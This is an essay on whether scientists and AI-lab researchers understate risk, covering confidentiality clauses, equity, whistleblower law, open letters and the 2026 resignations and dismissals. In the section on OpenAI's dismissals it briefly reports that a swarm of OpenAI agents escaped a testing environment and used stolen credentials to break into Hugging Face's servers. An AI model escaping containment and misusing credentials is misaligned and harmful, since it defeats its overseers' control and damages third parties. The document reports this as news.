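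Gyuleva told Aris that the result needs confirming, and Drew Shindell of Duke University was not yet convinced that the satellite data make a good test of models. Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026) reached a more moderate conclusion in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude*. Models with a sensitivity of 3°C to 5°C best matched the size of the energy imbalance, but most models understated how fast it had grown. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2025), Hansen and Kharecha were more than 99% confident that sensitivity is substantially above the IPCC's 3°C.

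If the IPCC did set its estimate too low, Gyuleva attributes this to the "really bad luck" that researchers tested their models against unusually cool decades. Someone who saw only the final numbers might have counted this as another case of reticence, so a run of low projections can't show that scientists held back. Shanklin's remark is more useful because it compares what scientists believed with what they published, but such remarks are rare and rely on memory.

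Climate scientists have probably understated some dangers, above all from melting ice. They seem to have done so more out of a habit of leaving out what they could not calculate than out of fear, though fear may have made them more comfortable with the habit.

### The price of a false alarm and of false reassurance

In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. They had measured high levels of a chlorine compound that destroys ozone, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole formed. An editorial in the Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and a scientist at another government agency hinted that the affair was "Chicken Little research". According to Brysse and colleagues, a NASA spokesman then said that the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Severe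 Arctic ozone loss occurred later, including a hole in 2011 comparable to some over Antarctica.

The scientists had warned of something that could happen, and their measurements were sound, but critics judged them by the outcome. In Morris's model, advisers already have a reason to fear that a warning will make people trust them less. Judging warnings by their outcomes gives them another reason, because a sensible warning about an unlikely disaster usually isn't followed by one.

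Italian scientists were accused of understating the danger after an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila on 6 April 2009. Tremors had shaken the area for months, and a government commission on major risks had met on 31 March to assess them. In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison.

Eos reported that prosecutors accused the seven of assessing the risk badly and falsely reassuring the public. Many reports wrongly described the crime as failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do reliably. According to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*, prosecutors said that De Bernardinis's calming statements had persuaded residents to sleep indoors on the night of the earthquake. Physics World reported that the trial judge held that the defendants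 had uncritically joined a "media operation" ordered by Guido Bertolaso, who ran Italy's civil protection department.

An appeals court cleared the six scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, which Mackinnon (2014) reported was suspended. Residents outside the courtroom shouted "shame". Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* reports that in November 2015 Italy's highest court upheld both the acquittals and De Bernardinis's conviction.

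Brysse and colleagues knew of no case in which environmentalists or the political left had attacked scientists for being too undramatic. The L'Aquila case shows that people can severely punish scientists for reassuring them, though the scientists there were eventually acquitted. But that earthquake came within a week of the experts' meeting, and survivors could take them to court.

### What carries over to AI

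These professional habits probably carry over to AI. Geologists who doubted the meteorite had no employer to please, and AI researchers learn similar rules about restraint and evidence. The habit of omission could matter even more. An AI company that published its test results but left out loss of control as too poorly understood would be making much the same choice as the IPCC did in 2007, and it would be omitting most of the danger that worries Hansen's counterparts in AI. Omissions can also make an estimate of risk too high, because governments and companies might respond to early accidents in ways that lower the risk but that nobody can model.

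Forecasts of extinction from AI can't be checked the way forecasts in other fields can. Torbjörn Törnqvist, who led the Tulane sea-level study, said that testing a climate projection "takes decades of observations", but no amount of waiting would let researchers score a forecast of extinction. They can score narrower forecasts, such as when an AI system will first pass a certain test, but someone with an excellent record on those may still be hiding what she thinks about extinction. The penalties are also uneven. A researcher who predicts catastrophe by 2030 can be ridiculed in 2031, as NASA's scientists were in 1992, but nobody would be left to punish a colleague who wrongly promised that humanity would survive. Smaller AI disasters could still lead to a trial like the one in L'Aquila.

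Climate scientists also mostly worked for universities and government agencies, and oil companies did not employ them to judge the safety of oil. Brysse and colleagues did acknowledge support from a Princeton programme that BP helped fund, but they still concluded that scientists had understated the threat. Hansen lost his grant even though he had a government job. But many AI safety researchers receive salaries, and often shares, from the companies whose products they assess, and the climate record is little guide to how much that changes what they say.

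## What do jobs, shares and contracts at frontier labs do to staff's public statements?

Researchers who join a frontier lab usually sign agreements that limit what they may say in public and receive part of their pay in shares that they lose if they leave too soon. Technology companies used such terms long before AI risk became a common concern, but the terms matter here because the people who sign them see the newest models before anyone else.

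A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to reveal what she learned at work. A non-disparagement clause forbids her to criticise the company, even if she relies only on public facts. Suppose Lena, the invented researcher, leaves a lab after signing both. She can't publish an alarming internal test result or call the company's published safety plan reckless. She can probably still say that she puts the risk at 30%, since that discloses nothing confidential and doesn't criticise the company. So these terms needn't lower her estimate, but they give her a reason to talk about AI in general and leave out her old employer, the subject she could say most about.

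Labs can also delay staff from moving to competitors. Former DeepMind employees told Business Insider that some staff on projects such as Gemini could not join a competitor for six months after leaving, and that senior researchers could face a year's wait, TechSpot reported. Some received full pay while they waited. A researcher who leaves in protest may therefore have to wait before another lab can hire her, although these terms don't restrict what she says.

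### What speaking out can cost in shares

Companies promise employees shares that they receive in stages, on a schedule called vesting. Suppose Lena works at Anthropic and holds 10,000 unvested shares. At $83 each, Anthropic's public offering price in November 2026, they are worth $830,000. She loses all of it if she resigns tomorrow to speak freely, but if she speaks while still employed, she loses it only if the company dismisses her. If she thinks the chance of dismissal is 10%, speaking while employed costs her $83,000 on average.

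Resigning costs less as shares vest. If 2,500 of Lena's shares vest each year, she would give up only $207,500 by resigning after three years, although many companies grant new shares as the old ones vest, which keeps the cost up. The cost of speaking depends on how likely she thinks dismissal is, and what happens to other people can change her estimate. OpenAI dismissed three employees in 2026, in disputed circumstances. If news like that raised Lena's estimate from 10% to 30%, the average cost of speaking would rise to $249,000, even though nobody at Anthropic had threatened her.

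The $83,000 average also makes the choice look easier than it is, because Lena will lose either nothing or $830,000, which may be most of what she owns. Jacob Coxon forfeited equity when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Listeners may reasonably take a warning more seriously when the speaker has paid for it.

Vested shares can still affect employees after they leave. *I'm just stuck* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Andrew Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, had about $700,000 in shares after eight months at the company. He could not sell them until OpenAI had gone public and a further waiting period had passed, and he called them a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He still told former colleagues on X that the frontier labs were overvalued and that they should sell if they could. His case suggests that owning shares doesn't silence everyone, though it is only a partial counterexample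 because he did not work on safety and his complaint was about money.

One person's criticism rarely moves a share price much. If Lena's warning cut the price by 1%, which would be a lot, she would lose $8,300 on 10,000 vested shares. The shares would more plausibly affect what she hopes is true, which could then bias her judgment through motivated reasoning.

### OpenAI's exit papers

Vested shares normally belong to the employee, whatever she says afterwards. But departing OpenAI staff received an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed, according to a Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, according to the same report (quoted in Willison, 2024).

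Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI governance, resigned in the spring of 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Time put the equity at stake at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo wrote on LessWrong that it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI later, although he had not yet decided what to say and was a little scared of media attention. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

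The secrecy of the agreement also misled outsiders, who could not tell a former employee with no criticism of OpenAI from one who had signed away the right to criticize it. The silence of people who left before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence of what they thought.

Vox published its report on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. He was responsible for them even if he signed them without reading closely.

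On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from their promises not to criticise it. The exceptions were people whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them.

The threat of losing equity could get people to sign even if, as Altman said, OpenAI never used the provision. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year earlier, wrote after OpenAI released him from the agreement that he had signed only to avoid losing his vested equity. His account is unusually direct evidence that a financial threat led someone to promise silence. It doesn't show how many people had criticism to offer, or whether any of it concerned extinction.

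### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo's refusal brought together a group of current and former lab employees, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's message, 13 of them published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They listed dangers ranging from entrenched inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. They said they knew things the public didn't, and that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies.

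The signatories asked the companies to make four promises. A company would not forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by interfering with vested shares. It would set up a way for staff to raise concerns about risk anonymously with its board, regulators and an independent expert body. It would let staff raise these concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. And it would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risk after other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that once the anonymous channel existed, staff should use it before going public with confidential information.

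All four signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, as did two former employees. Five other former OpenAI employees signed openly. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee who signed by name. The group is too small to prove much, but this is what one would expect if fear of losing a job mattered more than fear of breaching an old contract. The signatories gave no odds of catastrophe. They wanted permission to criticise, which a person can want at almost any level of worry.

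### Anthropic's concealed agreements

In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also asked at least some people to promise never to criticise it or mention the promise. Nanda, who worked at Anthropic before joining Google DeepMind, had signed an agreement himself.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, answered in the same discussion. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied such promises to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He conceded that this conflicted with the company's mission and said Anthropic had begun removing the terms. He added that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against anyone who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention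 them. Nanda, who had signed one when he left in 2022, disputed that his had been unclear.

A departing Anthropic employee who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company gave up severance pay, while an OpenAI employee who refused risked losing shares she had already earned. But the result looked similar to outsiders, because people who signed at either lab could not tell their listeners about the promise. Anthropic described itself as the company that took safety most seriously, and some of the people best placed to judge that claim had agreed not to dispute it.

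### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Two years later a similar dispute began at Google DeepMind. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who worked on AI to run electricity grids more efficiently, resigned on 20 October 2026 over Google's contracts with the Israeli government and the Pentagon. She spoke out despite a lifetime non-disparagement clause. She had always been ready for Google to fire her, but she told Breese (2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*) that the risk of "being sued by Google is different".

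Her colleagues then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses, according to Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google's complicity* (2026). Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of them joined an internal discussion and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November, after reviewing one contract and interviewing two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation.

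Google replied that it did not enforce the clause against former employees and had changed its terms for new hires. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that existing contracts stayed the same and that staff wanted those changed too. A Google spokesperson said the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. One employee said of the clause, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

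The employee has a point, though companies also leave old terms in place out of inertia. Google's assurance covers people who have left, so a current employee who criticises the company is no safer than before. A later executive could also take a different view, whereas a changed contract would bind the company. And people tend to obey the contract they signed, even where a court would not enforce it. Liguori told Ette Media that people's perception of the boundaries differs from "the real boundaries". Engadget's *California judge says Google's non-disclosure agreements violate state law* describes an earlier ruling that Google's confidentiality agreements broke state labour law, partly because they stopped an employee from discussing his job with potential employers.

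Liguori thinks the greatest danger from AI may come when it works exactly as its makers intended. Her warning was not about extinction, so her case is evidence about the clause but not about how researchers state their p(doom). Google has accidentally created a useful comparison. If new hires without the clause speak more bluntly about the company than colleagues who have it, the clause probably matters. The comparison would need to account for new hires having more unvested shares to lose.

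### Pay, careers and the wish to stay

A researcher who loses a lab job may also take a large pay cut. In 2025 Anthropic advertised salaries of more than $300,000 for alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend. The UK's AI Security Institute, which competes for some of the same people, advertised packages of up to £145,000, or roughly $190,000. Many assistant professors of computer science earn less. The better-funded nonprofits can offer salaries closer to the labs', but they have no shares to give. If Lena's 10,000 shares vest over four years, they add $207,500 a year to her salary. Moving to the British institute would then cut her income from more than $500,000 a year to less than $200,000.

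Lena would lose that much only if no other lab would hire her. Frontier labs compete hard for researchers, and a rival might hire her the week after Anthropic dismissed her. But there are only a few such labs, and the others may see someone who has publicly attacked one of them as a risk.

The same thought can affect people who have never worked at a lab. A doctoral student who hopes to join one has signed nothing and owns no shares, but she knows that people there will read her blog posts when she applies in two years. She may have little to fear from giving a high estimate of the risk. Anthropic's chief executive has put it at 10% to 25%, so the company is unlikely to turn her down for saying 20%. She has more reason to worry about writing that Anthropic should stop training new models.

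Some of the pull toward moderate claims isn't financial. Lab researchers often like their colleagues, find the work absorbing, and can study models that outsiders can't. Liguori knew nothing about Google's Israeli contract when she joined, and her own project had an obviously good purpose. She later called such work "building the nice face of the devil". Most of her colleagues presumably saw it as worthwhile research, and they may have been right, but having worthwhile research to do makes it easier not to think about the rest of the company.

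Many people also stay because they believe they can do more good inside. Suppose Lena expects to help decide next year whether her lab releases a dangerous model. If she attacks the company now, she may lose her say in that decision. Keeping quiet could be the right choice, as it can be for Morris's adviser. But there will always be another decision to influence, so the same argument will usually justify silence next year too, and Lena can't easily tell whether she is being patient or has stopped objecting. She could guard against this by writing down in advance which decision would make her speak out.

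Recent experience at Google is discouraging for people who rely on influencing a company from within. More than 600 employees signed a petition to its chief executive against a Pentagon contract, and Google signed the contract anyway. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, describes lobbying senior managers against the deal and then leaving. Google did give its assurance about former staff within weeks of Liguori's resignation, but a contract clause is a much smaller concession than giving up a Pentagon contract. Successful persuasion inside a company rarely becomes public, so outsiders mostly hear about the failures.

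### Which warnings the law protects

Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report specific facts to the authorities. They are therefore more likely to cover an employee who reports, "My lab released a model that had failed its own test for help with making pathogens," than one who says, "I think there's a 30% chance that AI takes control from humanity by 2050, and my lab is making it worse."

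California's SB 53 protects employees whose job at a frontier developer is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger that arises from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. The law also forbids contracts that prevent such reports, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. So SB 53 would protect Lena if she reported the failed test to the attorney general, but not if she took it to a newspaper. It would give her almost no protection for sharing her 30% estimate with anyone, because a general forecast doesn't identify a specific danger.

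The "Right to Warn" letter complained that whistleblower law focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried its signatories were still legal. SB 53 partly addresses that complaint, since it covers dangers as well as violations, but it falls well short of what the signatories wanted. William Saunders, who signed the letter, defined a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in the future (*My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*). Both of Lena's statements would count under his definition.

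Congress has considered wider protection. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would cover staff who report violations of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. It too would do little for someone who only has an opinion about how likely harm is. Whistleblower groups also worried about losing state protections. In December 2025, Transparency International U.S. (2025) and its allies wrote to oppose any federal measure that would override state AI laws, saying it would threaten whistleblowers inside AI companies.

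The European Union's AI Act extends an existing whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who go to the press only in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public faces imminent danger. Because it focuses on breaches, it does not cover most forecasts about AI risk.

Google DeepMind's London staff work under British law. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any clause that would stop a worker from blowing the whistle in the public interest, as the law firm Riaa Barker Gillette explains, so DeepMind's lifetime clause was never as strong as it looked. But the law protects only disclosures of information, and British courts have been reluctant to count a bare opinion as information. Workers must also meet further conditions before they can safely go to the press. Planned British limits on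 non-disparagement clauses won't help much, because they concern harassment and discrimination and will not apply to agreements already signed, according to Clifford Chance's *Restrictions on non-disclosure agreements* (2026).

People must fit their objections to the law. Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026) describes the claim of a dismissed Google engineer, who argued that they had been alerting colleagues to a breach of the legal duty to prevent genocide. An engineer who thinks their company is endangering humanity has no comparable duty to point to, because no law forbids a company to run a 10% risk of extinction as such.

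There are decent reasons for this gap. If the law protected every opinion about future harm, a company would struggle to dismiss any employee who had once criticised it, even for poor work. An employer also has some right to expect that its staff won't attack it in public every week. Lena's best protection for the second statement may be California's ban on employers controlling their employees' political activities. She might be able to rely on it if she campaigned for a law to halt large training runs.

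### What investors have a right to know

Companies that sell shares to the public have a legal reason to mention catastrophic risk. In the United States they must file an S-1, which describes the main risks to the business. Buyers can sue if it contains a false statement or leaves out an important fact that it should have included. When Coxon's resignation drew attention to extinction risk two months before Anthropic's offering, the AI investor Azeem Azhar wrote that "this risk better appear on their S-1", and called whether it did the best test of whether people at the company seriously believed in the danger (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026).

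Leaving catastrophic risk out of a prospectus would be stronger evidence of what a company believes than including it. If the chief executive talks openly about catastrophe and the prospectus omits it, investors could fairly ask which account is true. But a company that thought the danger absurd might still include it, because lawyers list remote risks when a long list takes little effort and an omission can lead to a lawsuit. Dramatic language doesn't necessarily put investors off either. OpenAI's for-profit arm used to warn its investors that they would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and they kept investing.

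Securities law pushes companies to mention the danger of advanced AI in a prospectus, but hardly pushes them to say how large they think it is. Without giving a probability, a company can satisfy the law by writing that advanced AI might cause severe harm, which is much vaguer than what some of its researchers believe.

A stock market listing can make staff more careful about what they say in public. Before an offering, the law limits how a company may promote its shares outside the prospectus, and lawyers commonly tell employees to avoid public comment. Afterwards, shareholders who have lost money can quote an employee's warning in court as evidence that the company knew more than it disclosed. A frank prospectus reduces that risk, but the company's lawyers will still prefer that employees say no more than the prospectus does.

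## What happened when lab staff spoke bluntly in 2026?

In September 2025 safety researchers at several frontier labs argued online about whether to oppose their employers' race in public. Within a year some of their colleagues had done something close to that, so the researchers' fears can be compared with what happened.

### Why some researchers stayed quiet in 2025

The argument began with a LessWrong post, *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (Ishual and Bagiński, 2025), addressed to people who had joined AI companies to make AI safer. Ishual and Bagiński claimed that many of these people think the race is unacceptably likely to end in extinction or a permanent loss of control and would prefer a ban on AGI, and urged them to say so openly. An employee who wanted to protect her standing could leave out words like "insane", or say that her lab would cooperate if enough others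 did.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had signed the "Right to Warn" letter under his own name in 2024, gave the fullest defence of staying quiet. He disagreed with part of the post, because he thought a ban was politically unlikely and did not think every plan short of one was doomed. But he thought speaking out would often be a mistake even for a lab employee who agreed with the post. He argued that her statement would achieve nothing if nobody noticed it, and that if people did, colleagues annoyed by the trouble it caused the lab would listen to her less.

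Nanda did not expect a lab to fire anyone for speaking bluntly in public, because that could create a martyr. He worried that senior managers would start to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and ignore their advice. He preferred internal channels, such as a memo to colleagues or a frank comment in a company-wide chat, because these could change minds without embarrassing the company.

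Talking to journalists carried a more definite risk. Nanda guessed that large companies let employees do it only while they trust them not to produce an alarming headline. An employee who broke that trust would probably lose permission, and she would risk her job only if she kept giving interviews against instructions. Researchers could say more by using jargon, such as "self exfiltration" instead of "escape the data center". Nanda admitted that podcast listeners who assumed he was saying everything he thought might draw the wrong conclusions. He thought this was a real drawback but worth accepting. Few serving lab researchers have described moderating their wording so directly.

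Nate Soares of MIRI answered that the silence misled officials. Labs often said AI was risky, but their staff rarely said they wanted somebody to stop everyone, themselves included, and several elected officials had told Soares they noticed. He suggested that researchers mention this wish in a friendly aside before or after the technical part of an interview. If a company withdrew permission over that, he thought they should raise it with senior managers and consider leaving if the managers backed the decision.

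Nanda also said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, publicly asked for a shutdown, and he doubted that a few more voices would matter when Geoffrey Hinton was already saying it. Soares agreed that 50 would be hard to reach, but he thought a dozen respected people inside one lab could still change what their colleagues, and eventually the head of the lab, felt able to say.

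The pressure varied among other commenters. An Anthropic employee regularly argued inside the company that a global moratorium would be better than the present race, and had not suffered much for it, but did not expect the same at other labs. An OpenAI employee thought the chance of AI killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades was tiny, so his calm was presumably sincere. A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind remembered a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly. At one point he hardly cared whether he stayed at OpenAI, yet he was still scared of angering people enough to be fired, so salary and shares can't explain his fear.

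### A letter that executives could sign

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk of AI advancing beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

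akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, which shows 1,134 signatories, including 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. The total later passed 1,300. Nanda signed, as did Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who both made news in September.

Only a minority of staff at each lab signed the open letter. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes a calculation based on LinkedIn headcounts that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, because some of the Google signatories worked in other parts of the company, such as its cloud business.

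Most employees who signed the letter were not defying their employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The share of staff who signed was highest at Anthropic and lowest at Google, whose official account had not commented when the first reports came out. People could be more willing to speak up when their bosses approve, but Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about AI, which would produce the same ranking.

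Meta is a better test. On the day of the letter, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that preaching AI doom and centralising control was the more dangerous course, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and dozens of colleagues had signed the letter, though some of them may not have known that Zuckerberg would object.

Nearly a quarter of the signatories, 267 people, withheld their names, which suggests that some saw a risk in signing. They may have worried less about their managers than about strangers online or future employers. In 2024, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter stayed anonymous, whereas by 2026 hundreds of lab employees were willing to be named. But the 2024 signatories were criticising their companies, while the 2026 signatories were making a request that two of the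 companies supported.

The organisers achieved this breadth by keeping the letter vague. thezvi thought that they had said about as much as they could without losing signatures, and that the ambiguity was deliberate. Soares called the result "softpedaling". The letter begins with the hope that AI could make the future dramatically better, an outcome it calls "not guaranteed". Soares thought "not guaranteed" was a strange way to describe a disagreement over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2% to 20% or more than 90%. He also noted that readers might take "emerging risks" to mean AI systems that sometimes break out of a test, while signatories could have in mind AI that replaces humanity.

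Stefan Rahmstorf made a similar point about climate reports, saying that a large group of authors tends to settle on the least that all of them can accept. Someone who signs such a text hasn't necessarily moderated her claims, because she can say more elsewhere. The organisers let signatories add personal comments, and 70 of the 1,134 did so on the first day. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that countries might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. These comments were much closer to what Ishual and Bagiński had asked for, but few signatories wrote one.

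### Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' replies

In early September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they trusted themselves more than their rivals.

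Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity to say this. He had worked there for four months, and staff had to stay for six before their shares vested, he told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, which would gain value if his warning drove customers away from Anthropic. But he had accused both companies, and a government slowdown would probably hurt OpenAI too, so those shares gave him little reason to exaggerate.

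He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He was predicting where the race would lead and exposed no misconduct.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, putting the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes the rest of the post, where he said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

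The second part of the post, which said that Anthropic has no plan for its central safety problem, was probably riskier for him than the number. It gave critics something to quote while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. His number was in the same range as Amodei's own estimate, so an employee who says "more than 10%" is agreeing with the chief executive.

Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and stressed that he was speaking for himself. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If so, the people with the most shares are also the most worried, which is the opposite of what we would expect if owning shares simply made people more optimistic. But Marks can observe only what his colleagues tell him, and senior staff may be more willing to admit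 their worry because they are harder to replace. A company founded by worried people may also have promoted other worried people.

News reports from that week mention no penalty for Hubinger or Marks, and The Next Web reported that Anthropic had not responded to Coxon's resignation. This fits Nanda's guess that labs would not fire people for their opinions. The coverage is weaker evidence about his main worry, because reporters wouldn't hear about a manager who stops asking a researcher for advice.

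A few days after Coxon's post, Joe Benton explained on his own site why he had left Anthropic's safety team. He had left two weeks earlier, before Coxon, and was about to join METR (Benton, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026). He had planned to write about his reasons at some point, and Coxon's resignation made him do it sooner. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported his move together with that of Josh Engels, a Google researcher who was also leaving for independent safety work. Coxon's resignation did not cause Benton's, though the headline makes it sound as if Coxon had started a wave of resignations.

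Benton wrote that many of his former colleagues were "terrified by the risks of the systems they are building". He vouched for Hubinger, his former manager, who had worked on these problems for almost a decade, starting long before there was much money in language models. He said his warning was not about any one company, though he thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly by luck.

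### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact.

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information. Some of it may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

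A week later the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they followed the company's norms at the time. Korbak had needed close contact with METR to build trust, and OpenAI was still writing its policies for such an investigation while it was going on. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, which means people can follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes as it works. He said he had consulted his managers, dealt with board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

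Wang had access to an executive's email to help with recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it didn't. She then opened a sensitive email by accident, and says she told the executive within minutes.

The three also denied leaking a story to The Information, a technology news site, about a new kind of model that is harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their work. Another rumour concerned a memo to the board, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

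OpenAI said it dismissed the researchers after "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give specifics or link the dismissals to METR.

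Much of this is a dispute over whether OpenAI had allowed what Korbak, Balesni and Wang did. Korbak agrees that he talked to METR a great deal, Balesni that he shared material with outsiders, and Wang that she opened the email. Korbak says the head of safety told him, but never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says he broke its rules on information. Both could be true if the way he communicated with METR broke those rules.

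The timing and the choice of people look bad for OpenAI. It dismissed three safety employees at once, and two of them had helped investigate an embarrassing failure. Balesni thinks the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. But staff who work with outside groups are also the most likely to break a rule about sharing information, so an honest investigation could easily have identified the same people. Both sides have an obvious interest in their own account, and outsiders can't tell which is right without the investigation's findings.

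It seems unlikely that OpenAI dismissed them for their opinions about risk. Wang had signed the July letter, but by Korbak and colleagues' count, so had 393 other OpenAI employees, including the company's chief scientist and its head of safety. The three also say that Wang coined the term "pacing", which the company's leaders had since adopted.

The dismissals could frighten other employees whatever the motive. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if normal conduct last month is a reason for sudden dismissal now, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Suppose Lena, the invented researcher, works at OpenAI and wants to send an outside evaluator a draft with the sensitive parts removed. She would have sent it in September, but in October she doesn't send it because she doesn't know whether Balesni lost his job for doing the same thing. That is sensible even if OpenAI was right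 to dismiss all three, because it hasn't told her what they did wrong.

OpenAI could easily reduce this effect by publishing rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, as the three asked. Employers often have good reasons not to discuss a dismissal, including the privacy of the people they dismissed, but OpenAI could publish these rules without discussing anyone's case.

### Opinions and information

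In these episodes the labs tolerated even stark opinions. Hubinger said publicly that AI might kill everyone and that his employer had no plan to prevent it. Gao and Carroll used similarly strong language while working at OpenAI. The employees who lost their jobs were accused of mishandling information.

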